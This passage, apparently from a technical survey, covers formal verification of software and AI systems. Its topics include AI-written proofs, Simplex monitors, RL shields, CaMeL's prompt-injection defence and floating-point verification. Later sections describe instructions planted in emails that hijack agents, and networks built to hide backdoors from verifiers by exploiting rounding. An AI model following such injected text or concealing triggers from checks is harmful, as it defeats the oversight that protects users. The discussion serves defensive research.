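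A later test repeated some of the Lean tasks with newer models, and the leading American ones did about as well as earlier models when they had to answer without reasoning first. Such scores are weak evidence of what models can achieve when they have time to revise their work. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, models translated the formal statements of a textbook from Rocq, another proof language, into Lean. A program used each original statement to generate a specification for its translation, and the models proved 97% of their 1,276 translations correct.

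Theorem, a verification company, then worked with Anthropic on software already in use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software.

Anthropic and Theorem derived the specifications from fuzz tests, each of which targets one entry point of a library and checks for crashes. They turned each test into a statement that for any input under 64 MB, the program ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points and took a few weeks.

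The proofs are about machine instructions for RISC-V, a type of processor. Claude wrote them in Rocq, whose kernel checked them. They total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). A program with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

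A proof can't succeed if the program has a bug that violates the specification. OpenNET reports that while working on the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. The proofs for programs like this apply to the repaired version, so users benefit only once they install it. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the specifications Claude couldn't prove, along with the proofs for programs that needed no changes, and has invited others to check them.

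OpenNET describes two further results that are stronger than a proof that a program never crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter matches a formal description of the behavior of CPython, Python's standard implementation.

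### Code that nobody designed for proof

The libraries' programmers hadn't written their code with verification in mind, which until recently would have made a proof impractical. Even though the developers of the seL4 kernel avoided C features that complicate proofs, such as pointers to local variables, the proof took about 20 person-years.

If AI can prove useful properties of existing code within weeks, developers have less reason to design ordinary software around the needs of a proof tool, whether by using a restrictive language or by rewriting a working library.

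A program's design still makes some difference to how easily it can be verified. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out that code can be correct and yet very hard to prove anything about. For example, a proof tool may easily handle a function that goes through a list from the front, but struggle with one that starts from the back. A good design makes the proof shorter, and a model that gets stuck on a proof can sometimes rewrite the code. The programs that Claude failed to verify may have needed such a rewrite.

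But AI may not be able to write similar proofs about large neural networks any time soon. Programmers usually have a reason to think their code won't crash. For instance, a loop stops before the end of a list, or an earlier line rejects files that are too long. To write the proof, the AI has to find these reasons and spell them out in full. A trained network may behave well without anyone knowing a reason that a proof could use. It may also behave well only on most inputs, in which case it can't be proved to behave well on all of them.

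### What people still have to review

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, objects that the proof is the only part that doesn't need human review. People still have to check the definitions, the model of the machine and the prover itself, and a mistake in any of them can undermine the proof's claim about all inputs. A test that reveals a bug is easier to confirm, because it shows only that one bad input exists and anyone can run it again.

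Keles welcomes proofs about compiled code because they reduce what people have to trust. People no longer have to trust the compiler, and one model of the processor works for programs in any language. But he calls the remaining trusted base "still huge", since it includes models of the processor and of how Linux runs a program. In the Anthropic study, these models assume that a program has a single thread, uses a fixed amount of memory and loads no libraries while it runs, which isn't true of many real programs.

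Most laptops and servers also don't use RISC-V processors, so their machine code differs from the code in the proofs. This gap may soon close. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the type of processor in most PCs. x86 is considerably harder to model than RISC-V, and the two companies believe this is the first such proof published.

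Keles also worries about the volume of new proofs. Experts reviewed seL4 closely and built other systems on it, and they still found bugs. He guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, far more than experts can review in this way. He wants people to stop using that phrase and instead state which properties of a program have been proved and what the proof assumes.

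There is good evidence that the statements need checking. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files (13%) accompanying OpenAI's mathematical papers didn't state the theorem that the paper claimed. Those files could be compared with the theorem written in the paper, but software often has no such text to check against. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a case in which an Anthropic manager used a couple of short prompts to have Claude formalize the code of a toolkit for AI agents, which led to 16 bug fixes. They accept that the bugs were real but argue that this doesn't yet show the code is correct, because the model also chose what to describe and what to assume. Their company sells verification services, so they have an interest in saying this, but the argument is sound.

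Keles is right that these parts need review, though some need much less than others. All 239 proofs in the Anthropic study can share one model of the processor, so a mistake in it only has to be fixed once. Engineers can also test such a model by running the same programs on it and on a real processor. In a similar test, according to OpenNET, the Python interpreter gave the same result as CPython on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs, and the differences were known edge cases.

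Software can also do part of the review. Keles mentions Comparator, a tool that is becoming the standard way to validate new Lean proofs. It checks that a proof establishes exactly the statement a person has approved and uses no extra assumptions. It would have caught files that prove a different theorem, if someone had written the right statement first.

Specifications are the hard part because each program needs its own, and the methods for checking specifications against the author's intent have so far mostly handled short programs. This helps explain why the projects above took their specifications from something that already existed. The fuzz tests defined a crash, zlib had a published standard, CPython had a known behaviour, and Theorem's translations had an original. In these cases, AI has made verification much easier, but it hasn't done the same for specification.

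### Abilities without a known program

For many abilities, nobody knows what program to write. Researchers spent decades writing rules for recognising objects in photographs, and trained networks then outperformed those rules by a wide margin. No one has written rules that hold a conversation as well as a language model does.

A readable program helps because it has a structure that someone understands, such as the 31 nodes of the Pong tree or a memory that holds only a carried 1. Rewriting a network as code does not by itself provide such a structure. An engineer could print the image classifier VGG-16 as source code, with its 138 million parameters as constants, but the code would be no easier to read or verify than the network.

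Length alone is less of an obstacle than it used to be, since AI can write proofs far longer than people can. Future models might also discover programs for tasks that human programmers have been unable to solve. But a program that recognises pedestrians in images would still lack a specification to prove it against, for the same reason a network does.

Keles makes a similar distinction for ordinary software, where correctness is harder to define the closer the software is to its users. He compares a database to a car's engine, which has a clear function, and a user interface to the car's seat, for which there is no formula.

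However, many useful tasks do have a known program. A language model asked to calculate taxes or plan a delivery route can write a program that does the job each time without the model. Where the rules are exact, as in a tax code, the program could also come with a proof that it follows them. If a task needs the network every time, proved code can only supervise the network.

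## Enclosing a learned component in proved software

To supervise a network, a program has to detect proposals that could lead to an accident and have something safe to do instead. It doesn't need to reproduce the network's reasoning. Engineers can prove that such a program works without proving anything about the network, so the network can be any size.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains this idea, which dates from 2001, with a sorting problem. Engineers have a slow sorting program they have proved correct and a fast, complicated one they can't verify. They enclose the fast program in a small proved one, which lets it rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or change any. The small program then checks in one pass that the items are in order. If they aren't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program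 sorts the list instead.

The output is always a correctly sorted list, whatever the fast program does. Sha notes that the proof would still hold if a person did the sorting instead. The restriction on changing items matters as much as the final check. Without the restriction, a faulty program could return 1, 2, 3 for every list of three numbers and pass the check, because those numbers are in order.

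This works because checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it. But nobody can look at a steering command and tell whether it is the right one, so Sha checks only whether the system could still be brought to safety after carrying it out.

### The Simplex architecture

Sha's Simplex architecture consists of a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. The main controller performs well but is unverified. The backup is simple and proved, but may perform much worse. In each cycle, the main controller proposes a command and the monitor calculates what state the command could lead to. If the backup could keep the system safe starting from that state, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise the backup takes over. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, describes this as combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

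The design is older than today's AI, and the main controller doesn't have to be a neural network. Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Boeing wrote complex new software for its normal controller, while the secondary controller uses control laws from the 747 that had by then been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle. Another example is an infusion pump that lets a patient request more morphine by pushing a button. Nobody can verify the patient's behavior, so the rest of the system has to prevent an overdose.

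According to Sha, engineers have to prove three properties:

- **Protection:** faults in the main controller can't corrupt the backup or the software that decides between them.
- **Timeliness:** the proved parts always run in time.
- **Fault tolerance:** the backup works correctly despite every fault that the engineers have assumed possible.

Designers can easily overlook the need to protect the monitor from the main controller. Even a perfect monitor is useless if an error in the controller can overwrite the monitor's memory. A verified kernel such as seL4 can help by isolating the two programs from each other.

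### A monitor for a braking car

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. A network proposes ten times a second whether to accelerate, at up to 2 m/s². The backup brakes at 5 m/s², so stopping from a speed of v takes v²/(2 × 5) metres, which is 40 metres at the current speed.

Before the monitor lets the car accelerate for 0.1 seconds, it has to make sure that the car could still stop afterwards. During that time the car travels

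20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 metres.

It then has a speed of 20.2 m/s and needs

20.2² / 10 = 40.80 metres

to stop. The exact total is 42.814 metres, so the monitor rounds up and allows acceleration only if the gap is at least 42.82 metres. Otherwise the car brakes. For a speed v, maximum acceleration a, braking b and cycle time T, the condition is

gap ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b).

The proof that the car never hits the obstacle covers one cycle at a time. The car's state is recoverable if the gap is at least the stopping distance. If the monitor allows acceleration, the condition guarantees that the state is still recoverable 0.1 seconds later. If the car brakes, the gap and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so the state stays recoverable. A car that starts in a recoverable state therefore always remains in one, and it can't hit the obstacle because the gap never becomes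 negative.

Engineers can retrain or replace the network without redoing the proof. But the proof relies on assumptions about the brakes and the cycle time, and on the obstacle staying still. On ice, the car might brake at only 1 m/s² and need 200 metres to stop from 20 m/s.

The monitor is also a little stricter than necessary. If the network proposes to keep a constant speed, the car needs only 2 + 40 = 42 metres. At a gap of 42.5 metres, the monitor would brake even though the proposal is safe. A better monitor would calculate the distance for each proposal.

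### When the sensor is wrong

Suppose the sensor reports a gap of 50 metres when the true gap is 35. The monitor allows the car to accelerate, since 50 is more than 42.82. The car can't avoid a crash even if it brakes immediately, because it needs 40 metres to stop.

If the sensor keeps overstating the gap by 15 metres and the network accelerates whenever it can, the monitor allows the acceleration for three cycles before the backup brakes. By then the car is travelling at 20.6 m/s with 28.9 metres left, and it hits the obstacle at about 42 km/h. Based on the sensor's readings, it would have stopped with almost 1.5 metres to spare.

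The proof still holds, because it establishes that the car never hits the obstacle only if the sensor is accurate, and this sensor wasn't. Engineers can weaken that assumption by adding a margin to the braking threshold. If they know that the sensor never overstates the gap by more than 2 metres, the threshold becomes 44.82 metres. Allowing for errors of 15 metres would make the car brake much earlier than necessary most of the time. If the distance comes from a camera and a trained network, a bound on the error is hard to justify, as the work on perception contracts showed.

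A second sensor helps if the monitor always uses the shorter of the two distances. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule that if two components each fail at most once in n times, and their failures are independent, they fail together at most once in n² times. Two sensors that each fail once in 1,000 readings would then fail together once in a million. But fog can affect both a camera and a laser scanner, and then their failures aren't independent.

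Perception software can also report its uncertainty. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex design for vehicles and robots that use large pretrained models. It calls for an interface between perception and planning that carries an uncertainty estimate and outputs "unknown" when its assumptions fail. A monitor could respond to "unknown" by braking. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't help in the example above, where the sensor reports a wrong distance with no sign of error.

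### Shielding a system that is still learning

The braking monitor was simple enough to design by hand. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how to generate such monitors, called shields, automatically from a list of rules. The paper uses them in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards. A shield can prevent accidents during training as well as afterwards, which is important for a robot that learns in the real world.

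Engineers first write the rules in temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time. For a water tank, "G(level > 0)" means the level is always above zero. Engineers also need a rough model of how the environment can respond to each action. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which the system selects actions and the environment can respond in any way the model allows.

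To solve the game, the algorithm marks as lost every state that breaks a rule. It then marks every state in which each available action could lead to a lost state, and repeats this step until it finds no new ones. From the remaining states, the system can always avoid breaking a rule. The shield allows an action only if it leads to one of these states whatever the environment does.

In Alshiekh and colleagues' example, the tank holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while a valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The learning system must learn to save energy without letting the tank overflow or run dry.

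The shield stops the system from opening the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres. In three seconds, up to 6 litres can flow in, which could raise the level from 93 to 99, the highest safe level in the model. When the water gets low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres. If the valve then closes, up to 3 litres can flow out before it can open again. The algorithm found these limits by solving a game with 602 states, and generated the shield in less than a second.

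Engineers can put a shield before or after the learning system. A shield placed before it provides a list of safe actions to choose from. A shield placed after it replaces unsafe actions with safe ones, even if the network is already finished and its developers didn't design it for a shield. This second kind of shield has to stay in place after training, because the network may never have learned to avoid unsafe actions that the shield always corrected.

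Alshiekh and colleagues proved that a shield enforces its rules in every environment that fits the model. They also proved that it interferes no more than necessary. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action could lead to a violation whatever the system did afterwards.

In one test, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. With a shield, it learned faster and never crashed, even during training. An unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the shield enforced two rules about when to surface, and the system scored about as well as it did without the shield.

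These were easy environments for a shield. In *Seaquest*, the network's only input was the screen, but the shield got the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. A shield on a real car would have to get information such as a pedestrian's position from sensors. The driving shield took two seconds to compute, but it only had to track which side of the car was close to a wall.

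Alshiekh and colleagues consider the need for a model the main drawback of their method, but argue that a model is unavoidable when the environment affects which actions are safe. If the environment does something the model excludes, the algorithm counts the game as won, and the shield's guarantee no longer holds. In the water tank, this would happen if a pipe burst and 5 litres per second flowed out. The engineers can at least learn from such an event that their model was wrong.

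### Lyapunov and barrier functions

An algorithm can examine all 602 states of the water-tank game, but a car's position and speed vary continuously, so it has infinitely many states. For such systems, engineers can use a certificate, a function that assigns a number to each state. If they can prove certain facts about how that number changes, they don't have to calculate every path the system might take.

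A Lyapunov function is a certificate that a system settles into a desired state, such as a drone hovering in place. If x = 0 is the desired state, the function V has to satisfy two conditions in some region around it:

- V(0) = 0, and V(x) is positive for every other state x.
- V decreases over time whenever x isn't 0.

V works like the height of a marble in a bowl with friction. If the marble always loses height until it reaches the lowest point, we don't need its exact path to know where it ends up. The system must also be unable to leave the region, so engineers usually define the region as all states where V is below some level.

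One example in *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (2023) leads to the function

V = 1.5x² − xy + y².

It works, for example, for a system in which x changes at a rate of −y and y changes at a rate of x − y. V equals 1.25x² + (y − 0.5x)², so it is positive except when x and y are both zero. Its rate of change is −x² − y², which is negative except at the same point. Both conditions hold everywhere, so this system always settles at zero.

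A barrier function B is a certificate that a system never enters an unsafe state. It has three conditions:

- B is at most 0 in every possible starting state.
- B is positive in every unsafe state.
- The system can't go from a state where B is at most 0 to one where B is positive.

The braking monitor uses a function of this kind, B = v²/10 − gap. If the car has driven into the obstacle, its gap is negative, so B is positive. B is at most 0 exactly when the state is recoverable, and the monitor ensures that the third condition holds.

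When chance affects the system, a similar function can bound the probability of failure. If the function is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and never increases on average, then the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the function's starting value. For example, if it starts at 0.001, the probability of failure is at most 1 in 1,000. Mathematicians call such a function a supermartingale. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a University of Birmingham project that extends these certificates to requirements in temporal logic.

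For a complicated system, it can be very hard to find a suitable function, so researchers train a neural network to serve as the certificate. In *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020), the network first learns to satisfy the conditions at a set of sample points. A solver then searches the whole region for a state that violates them. If it finds one, that state is added to the sample and the network is trained again. In one example, the solver refuted the first two candidates and found no counterexample to the third, which proved that the conditions held throughout the region. *Automated and Sound Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions with SMT Solvers* (2020) uses the same loop for functions with a simpler form, which are easier to check.

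As with AI-written proofs, one has to trust only the solver that checked the certificate, not the process that found it. Ammann hopes to use this approach for systems such as power grids with neural controllers, for which a conventional proof may be infeasible.

The certificate is harder to check when a network controls the system directly, because the solver has to analyze both the controller and the certificate, and large networks lead to the same explosion of cases as before. If a monitor and a backup enforce the condition instead, as in the braking example, the solver doesn't have to analyze the controller. In both cases, the certificate applies to a mathematical model of the system, so it doesn't cover conditions outside that model, such as a stronger gust of wind than the model includes.

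### CaMeL and agents that use language

A language-model agent reads emails and websites and acts on them with tools, for example by sending messages or paying bills. The model receives the user's request and the text it finds as one stream of words, so it may follow instructions a stranger has put in an email. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which limits the effects of such text without changing the model. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes CaMeL's design and suggests improvements.

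Suppose a user asks an agent to find the latest invoice from their plumber and pay it. CaMeL divides the work between two language models:

1. The privileged model sees the request but not the emails. It writes a short program that searches the mailbox, gets the amount from the invoice and calls the payment tool.
2. The quarantined model reads the invoice and returns the amount in a fixed format. It can't call any tools.
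3. An interpreter runs the program. It labels each value with where it came from and who may see it, and keeps track of these labels when the program combines values.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the rules for that tool.

The privileged model wrote the program without seeing the invoice, so the invoice can't add a step. It can only affect values such as the amount, and the rules limit where those values can go. This guarantee holds even if neither model recognises a malicious email.

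CaMeL also makes the requirement easier to specify, because the requirement concerns where data came from, not what it means. "No text from an email may determine who receives a payment" is exact, whereas nobody can write a formula for "harmful email".

However, this rule doesn't ensure that the invoice states the right amount. According to Tallam and Miller, CaMeL by default rejects any tool call whose inputs depend on untrusted data, so it would refuse this payment. They report that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. Agents without such a defence also fail some tasks, so CaMeL didn't cause all the failures, but Tallam and Miller attribute many of them to its treating all untrusted data as equally risky.

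Stronger models can write better programs, but they can't complete a task that the rules forbid. Some requests also don't fit the design. If a user asks an agent to do whatever their manager asked for in the latest email, the privileged model can't write the program in advance, because the instructions are in the email.

Tallam and Miller propose sorting actions by risk. The agent could read public data after a basic check and would ask the user before using untrusted data to change their files. Emails, payments and other actions that the agent can't undo would still go through the full checks and would also need extra approval. This would probably allow more tasks, but the safety of some would depend on the user's attention. Tallam and Miller warn that people who get too many security prompts start approving them without reading them.

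CaMeL also has a large trusted base. It assumes that the user's own request is harmless. Someone has to write a rule for each tool, and a large company may have hundreds. The rules don't cover what the agent tells the user, so a summary could repeat a misleading sentence from a document. Information can also leak indirectly, for example through how long a program takes to run.

Above all, Tallam and Miller note that nobody had formally verified the interpreter. It runs a restricted version of Python, whose flexible features make programs hard to analyse. They suggest replacing Python with a minimal language that has only bounded loops and simple function calls. Engineers could then try to prove "noninterference", which means that secret inputs can't affect public outputs except through approved channels. Until someone does this, CaMeL encloses the language model in unproved software. Verifying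 the interpreter seems much more manageable than verifying the model, because people wrote the interpreter and know what it should do.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

The braking monitor relies on a model of the car, a rule against collisions and a proof that connects them. Dalrymple and colleagues, whose co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, want to extend this approach to much more powerful AI. They use "Guaranteed Safe AI" for any system that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee from three components:

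- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** shows that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

The verifier can check the AI system itself or only its output. If it checks only the output, developers don't need to understand the AI or train it in any particular way. For example, an AI could translate a program from C to Rust, and the verifier would prove that the new program behaves the same as the original.

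Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table shows some of the levels.

| Component | Low level | Intermediate level | High level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that people can't inspect | 3: cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification covers every possible world |
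| Specification (0 to 7) | 1: a group of people judges whether the system is safe | 3: handwritten rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: tests that would cover every input if they ran forever | 9: a sound upper limit on the probability of failure |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider a verifier of level 8 or higher necessary for strong guarantees. At level 8, after a limited time testing, the developers know how much of the system's behaviour the tests haven't covered. Level 10 adds to level 9 the requirement that people can read and check the proof themselves, which Dalrymple and colleagues consider unnecessary for a formal proof.

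These scales are useful because they show that "guaranteed" can mean very different things. But a high level for one component doesn't compensate for a low level in another. A flawless proof about an unreliable simulator is weak evidence about the real world. The braking monitor has a specification of level 3 and a verifier of level 9, and experts can easily audit its world model, yet it failed when the sensor was wrong.

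A simple calculation in the paper shows how errors in the world model accumulate. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each step, and the system provably meets its specification in the model, then it meets the specification in the real world for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>.

Suppose a monitor runs ten times a second and ε is one in a million. The guaranteed probability of staying safe is 96% after an hour of driving but only 42% after 24 hours, so guarantees over long periods require extremely accurate models. The real probability may be much higher, since not every error in the model causes an accident, but the proof doesn't show this.

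Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several ways to make models more reliable. One is to include uncertainty, for example by using many possible models and weighting them by how well they fit the data. People are very hard to predict, so the model can allow a range of human behaviour, such as another driver braking or accelerating at any rate their car is capable of. This is safer than a precise prediction, but it brings back the false alarms that Seshia and colleagues warned about.

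Their plan for self-driving cars resembles the Simplex architecture. The car has to follow a full set of rules in the situations its designers have modelled, and only a smaller set of core safety rules elsewhere. While it drives, monitors check whether the assumptions of the world model still hold. If they don't, or soon won't, a backup system that relies on weaker assumptions takes over. Such a monitor could have detected the faulty distance sensor if it had another source of information to check the sensor against.

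To make proofs less laborious, Dalrymple and colleagues propose training an AI only on mathematics and computer science and letting it interact only with a proof checker. They argue that it would then have little knowledge of the outside world and little opportunity to affect it. Since 2024, general-purpose language models have become very good at writing proofs without these restrictions, which has made this part of the plan less urgent. It is still unclear whether anyone can write an adequate world model and specification for a general-purpose AI.

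### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The British research agency ARIA has funded the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice. Its £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, who was first author on the Guaranteed Safe AI paper. ARIA wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas with mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would help build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that requires such guarantees before the AI's output takes effect.

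The programme had three strands. The first would develop languages and tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs. The second would develop the machine learning needed to use them, with £18 million for a single non-profit organisation. The third would test the results on tasks such as running energy networks and planning clinical trials.

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand in autumn 2025, close to the application deadline. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon appear in general-purpose models anyway. Before the cancellation, he had thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no team.

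In the updated programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann, who had replaced Dalrymple as director, moved the £18 million to the tools. Ammann wrote that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, for instance by protecting critical software from attacks.

ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of projects on physical systems, but existing projects could continue to their scheduled end. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says the reason was that progress in AI had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper can protect the public only if people can't get equally dangerous AI that has no gatekeeper.

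These changes don't show that the technical approach fails. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work because it expected others to do it sooner, and progress on software proofs since then suggests it was right. But the programme also dropped the demonstrations that would have tested the approach most directly, on physical systems that engineers have to model.

Most of the new work concerns ordinary software. ARIA is putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Under the rolling call on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, teams must build security-critical components with machine-checked proofs and state what those proofs assume. They work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team then attacks the results.

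There is some evidence that proved software holds up under attack. Ammann cites HACMS, a DARPA programme in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a manned helicopter. This is encouraging for the software around a learned component, but it doesn't test whether a world model is accurate.

Safeguarded AI is due to end in late 2027. Ammann still includes systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup among the programme's possible applications in areas such as energy and transport, once the tools have matured.

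## Designing hardware and software together

Most proofs about neural networks so far concern their equations, but a network runs as code on a chip, and the chip rounds almost every result. A proof about the equations may therefore not hold for the running network. To close this gap, engineers have to choose the number format, code, compiler and chip with the proof in mind.

### How rounding breaks a proof

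Networks usually calculate with floating-point numbers, which store a limited number of leading digits and the position of the point. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits. This is enough for every whole number up to about 16.8 million, but around 100 million the format can store only multiples of eight. The chip therefore rounds 100,000,001 back to 100,000,000, and

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0.

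The same numbers in another order give the correct answer:

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

A network's equations don't fix the order in which a unit adds its products. One unit may add thousands of them, and a graphics processor splits the additions among many small processors in a way that can depend on the chip and the software version. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) note in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that the usual file formats for exchanging networks don't record enough information to determine details such as this order.

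Rounding can also break a property that seems obvious from the formula. SoftSign, a function some networks use in place of the ReLU, computes x/(|x| + 1), which never falls as x rises. Manino and colleagues show that the 32-bit version can fall. It returns 0.9375 for x = 15 but 0.93749994 for x = 15.00000286. The second denominator should be 16.00000286, but 32-bit numbers just above 16 are twice as far apart as those just below it. The program therefore rounds the denominator up to 16.00000381, which makes the result too small.

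The monotone ReLU networks described earlier don't have this problem as long as the order of operations stays the same. Rounding can make two different numbers equal, but it never swaps their order, and neither do multiplication by a positive weight, addition or a ReLU.

The errors in these examples are tiny, but small errors can add up. In 1991 a Patriot air-defence battery in Saudi Arabia failed to stop a missile that killed 28 soldiers. The battery's software counted time in tenths of a second, which binary can't represent exactly, and after 100 hours its clock was wrong by a third of a second.

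### Networks that fool a verifier

Suppose a verifier proves that the score for "cat" stays ahead of every other score by at least 0.0000001. If rounding on the chip can shift the scores by ten times as much, the proof doesn't guarantee that "cat" will still score highest. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) presented an efficient method for finding inputs that disprove a complete verifier's claims that an ordinary trained network is robust. They also constructed networks that make an incomplete verifier give wrong results. They conclude that a verifier has to account for rounding both in the network's calculations and in its own.

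In 2021 Dániel Zombori and colleagues used rounding to hide a backdoor from a complete verifier. A simplified version uses the sum above as a switch. When the sum comes out as 1, part of the network changes the answer to "cat" for any image with a small mark in the corner. If the verifier's arithmetic gives 0, that part appears to do nothing, and the verifier certifies the network as robust. On a chip that adds in the other order, the sum is 1, so anyone who knows the mark can make the network answer "cat". Zombori and colleagues could disable their backdoor by changing the weights very slightly, but this defence was specific to their attack.

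Careful verifiers round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the calculated range always contains the exact result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that this isn't enough either. In the example, the exact result is 1. A verifier that subtracts first may calculate a range that contains only 1, while a chip that adds first gets 0. An attacker then only has to build the switch to turn on at 0.

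Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic operations and behave differently in deployment. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. The researchers also argue that accounting for every result a deployed network might produce takes much more computation than bounding the exact result. For example, the additions in a sum of just ten numbers can be ordered in more than 34 million ways.

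An honest developer is unlikely to build such a switch by accident. The attacks matter most when a company buys a network from a supplier it doesn't trust and accepts a proof as evidence that the network is safe.

### Making the arithmetic predictable

One solution is to use whole numbers, since adding them gives the same result in any order unless the total is too large to store. Designers can rule out an overly large total with a short calculation. If weights and inputs are 8-bit numbers from −128 to 127, no product is larger than 16,384, so a 32-bit total can hold the sum of about 131,000 products. Fixed-point arithmetic extends this to fractions by storing, for example, 3.14 as 314.

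The disadvantage is lower precision, which can make the network less accurate. The program also has to scale the total back down to 8 bits after each layer. That step also rounds, but designers can specify exactly how. A verifier for a quantized network has to model each of these steps, which can make its search harder than for exact arithmetic. Logic-gate networks avoid this problem because they contain no arithmetic.

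Designers can also keep floating-point numbers but always perform the operations in the same order. *Verification of Machine Learning Programs via Bitwise-Reproducible Operators* (Arun, St Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) uses operators that return the same result down to the last bit. Someone who doubts a result can then repeat the calculation and compare the two results.

Doing the additions in a fixed order makes the network slower. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab asked a language model the same question 1,000 times with all deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers because the order of the additions depended on how many other requests the server was handling. With a fixed order, all 1,000 answers were identical. But in a speed test with a smaller model, the fixed order took 42 seconds instead of 26.

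A third option is to leave the order open and prove that it can't matter. When a program adds n numbers in the 32-bit format, the error is at most about n × 0.00000006 times the sum of their sizes, whatever the order. For 1,000 numbers whose sizes add up to 10, that is 0.0006. If the gap between the two highest scores is provably larger than the largest possible total error, the proof also holds for the real network. When a network's layers can't stretch distances, the total error is at most the sum of the errors from each layer. In an ordinary network, though, each layer can magnify the errors of the ones before it, so the bound quickly becomes too large to be useful.

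### Verifying the code that runs

Engineers could apply a software verifier to the network's code instead of correcting a proof about its equations. The verifier would then work with the number format and order of operations that the code actually uses. Manino and colleagues tested eight leading verifiers on 912 pieces of C code, from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the right answer for each piece, either from trying all inputs or from how they had constructed it.

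On average, the tools gave a correct answer in 11% of cases, a wrong one in 3%, and no verdict in the rest. They couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. By contrast, the winner of the 2026 network-verification competition settled 94% of the questions it was given, some of them about far larger networks. The two sets of problems differ, but the gap is so wide that engineers mostly have to choose between proofs about idealised networks of a useful size and proofs about the code of very small ones.

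Part of the difficulty is that C doesn't specify the exact results of functions such as tanh, so each standard library may round them differently. Manino and colleagues therefore gave the verifiers explicit code for these functions, including a version with formally verified algorithms, but this hardly helped.

Most of the tools improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after the group released an earlier version of its benchmark. They had done badly before then partly because few of their developers had tried them on neural networks.

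### Verified compilers and circuits

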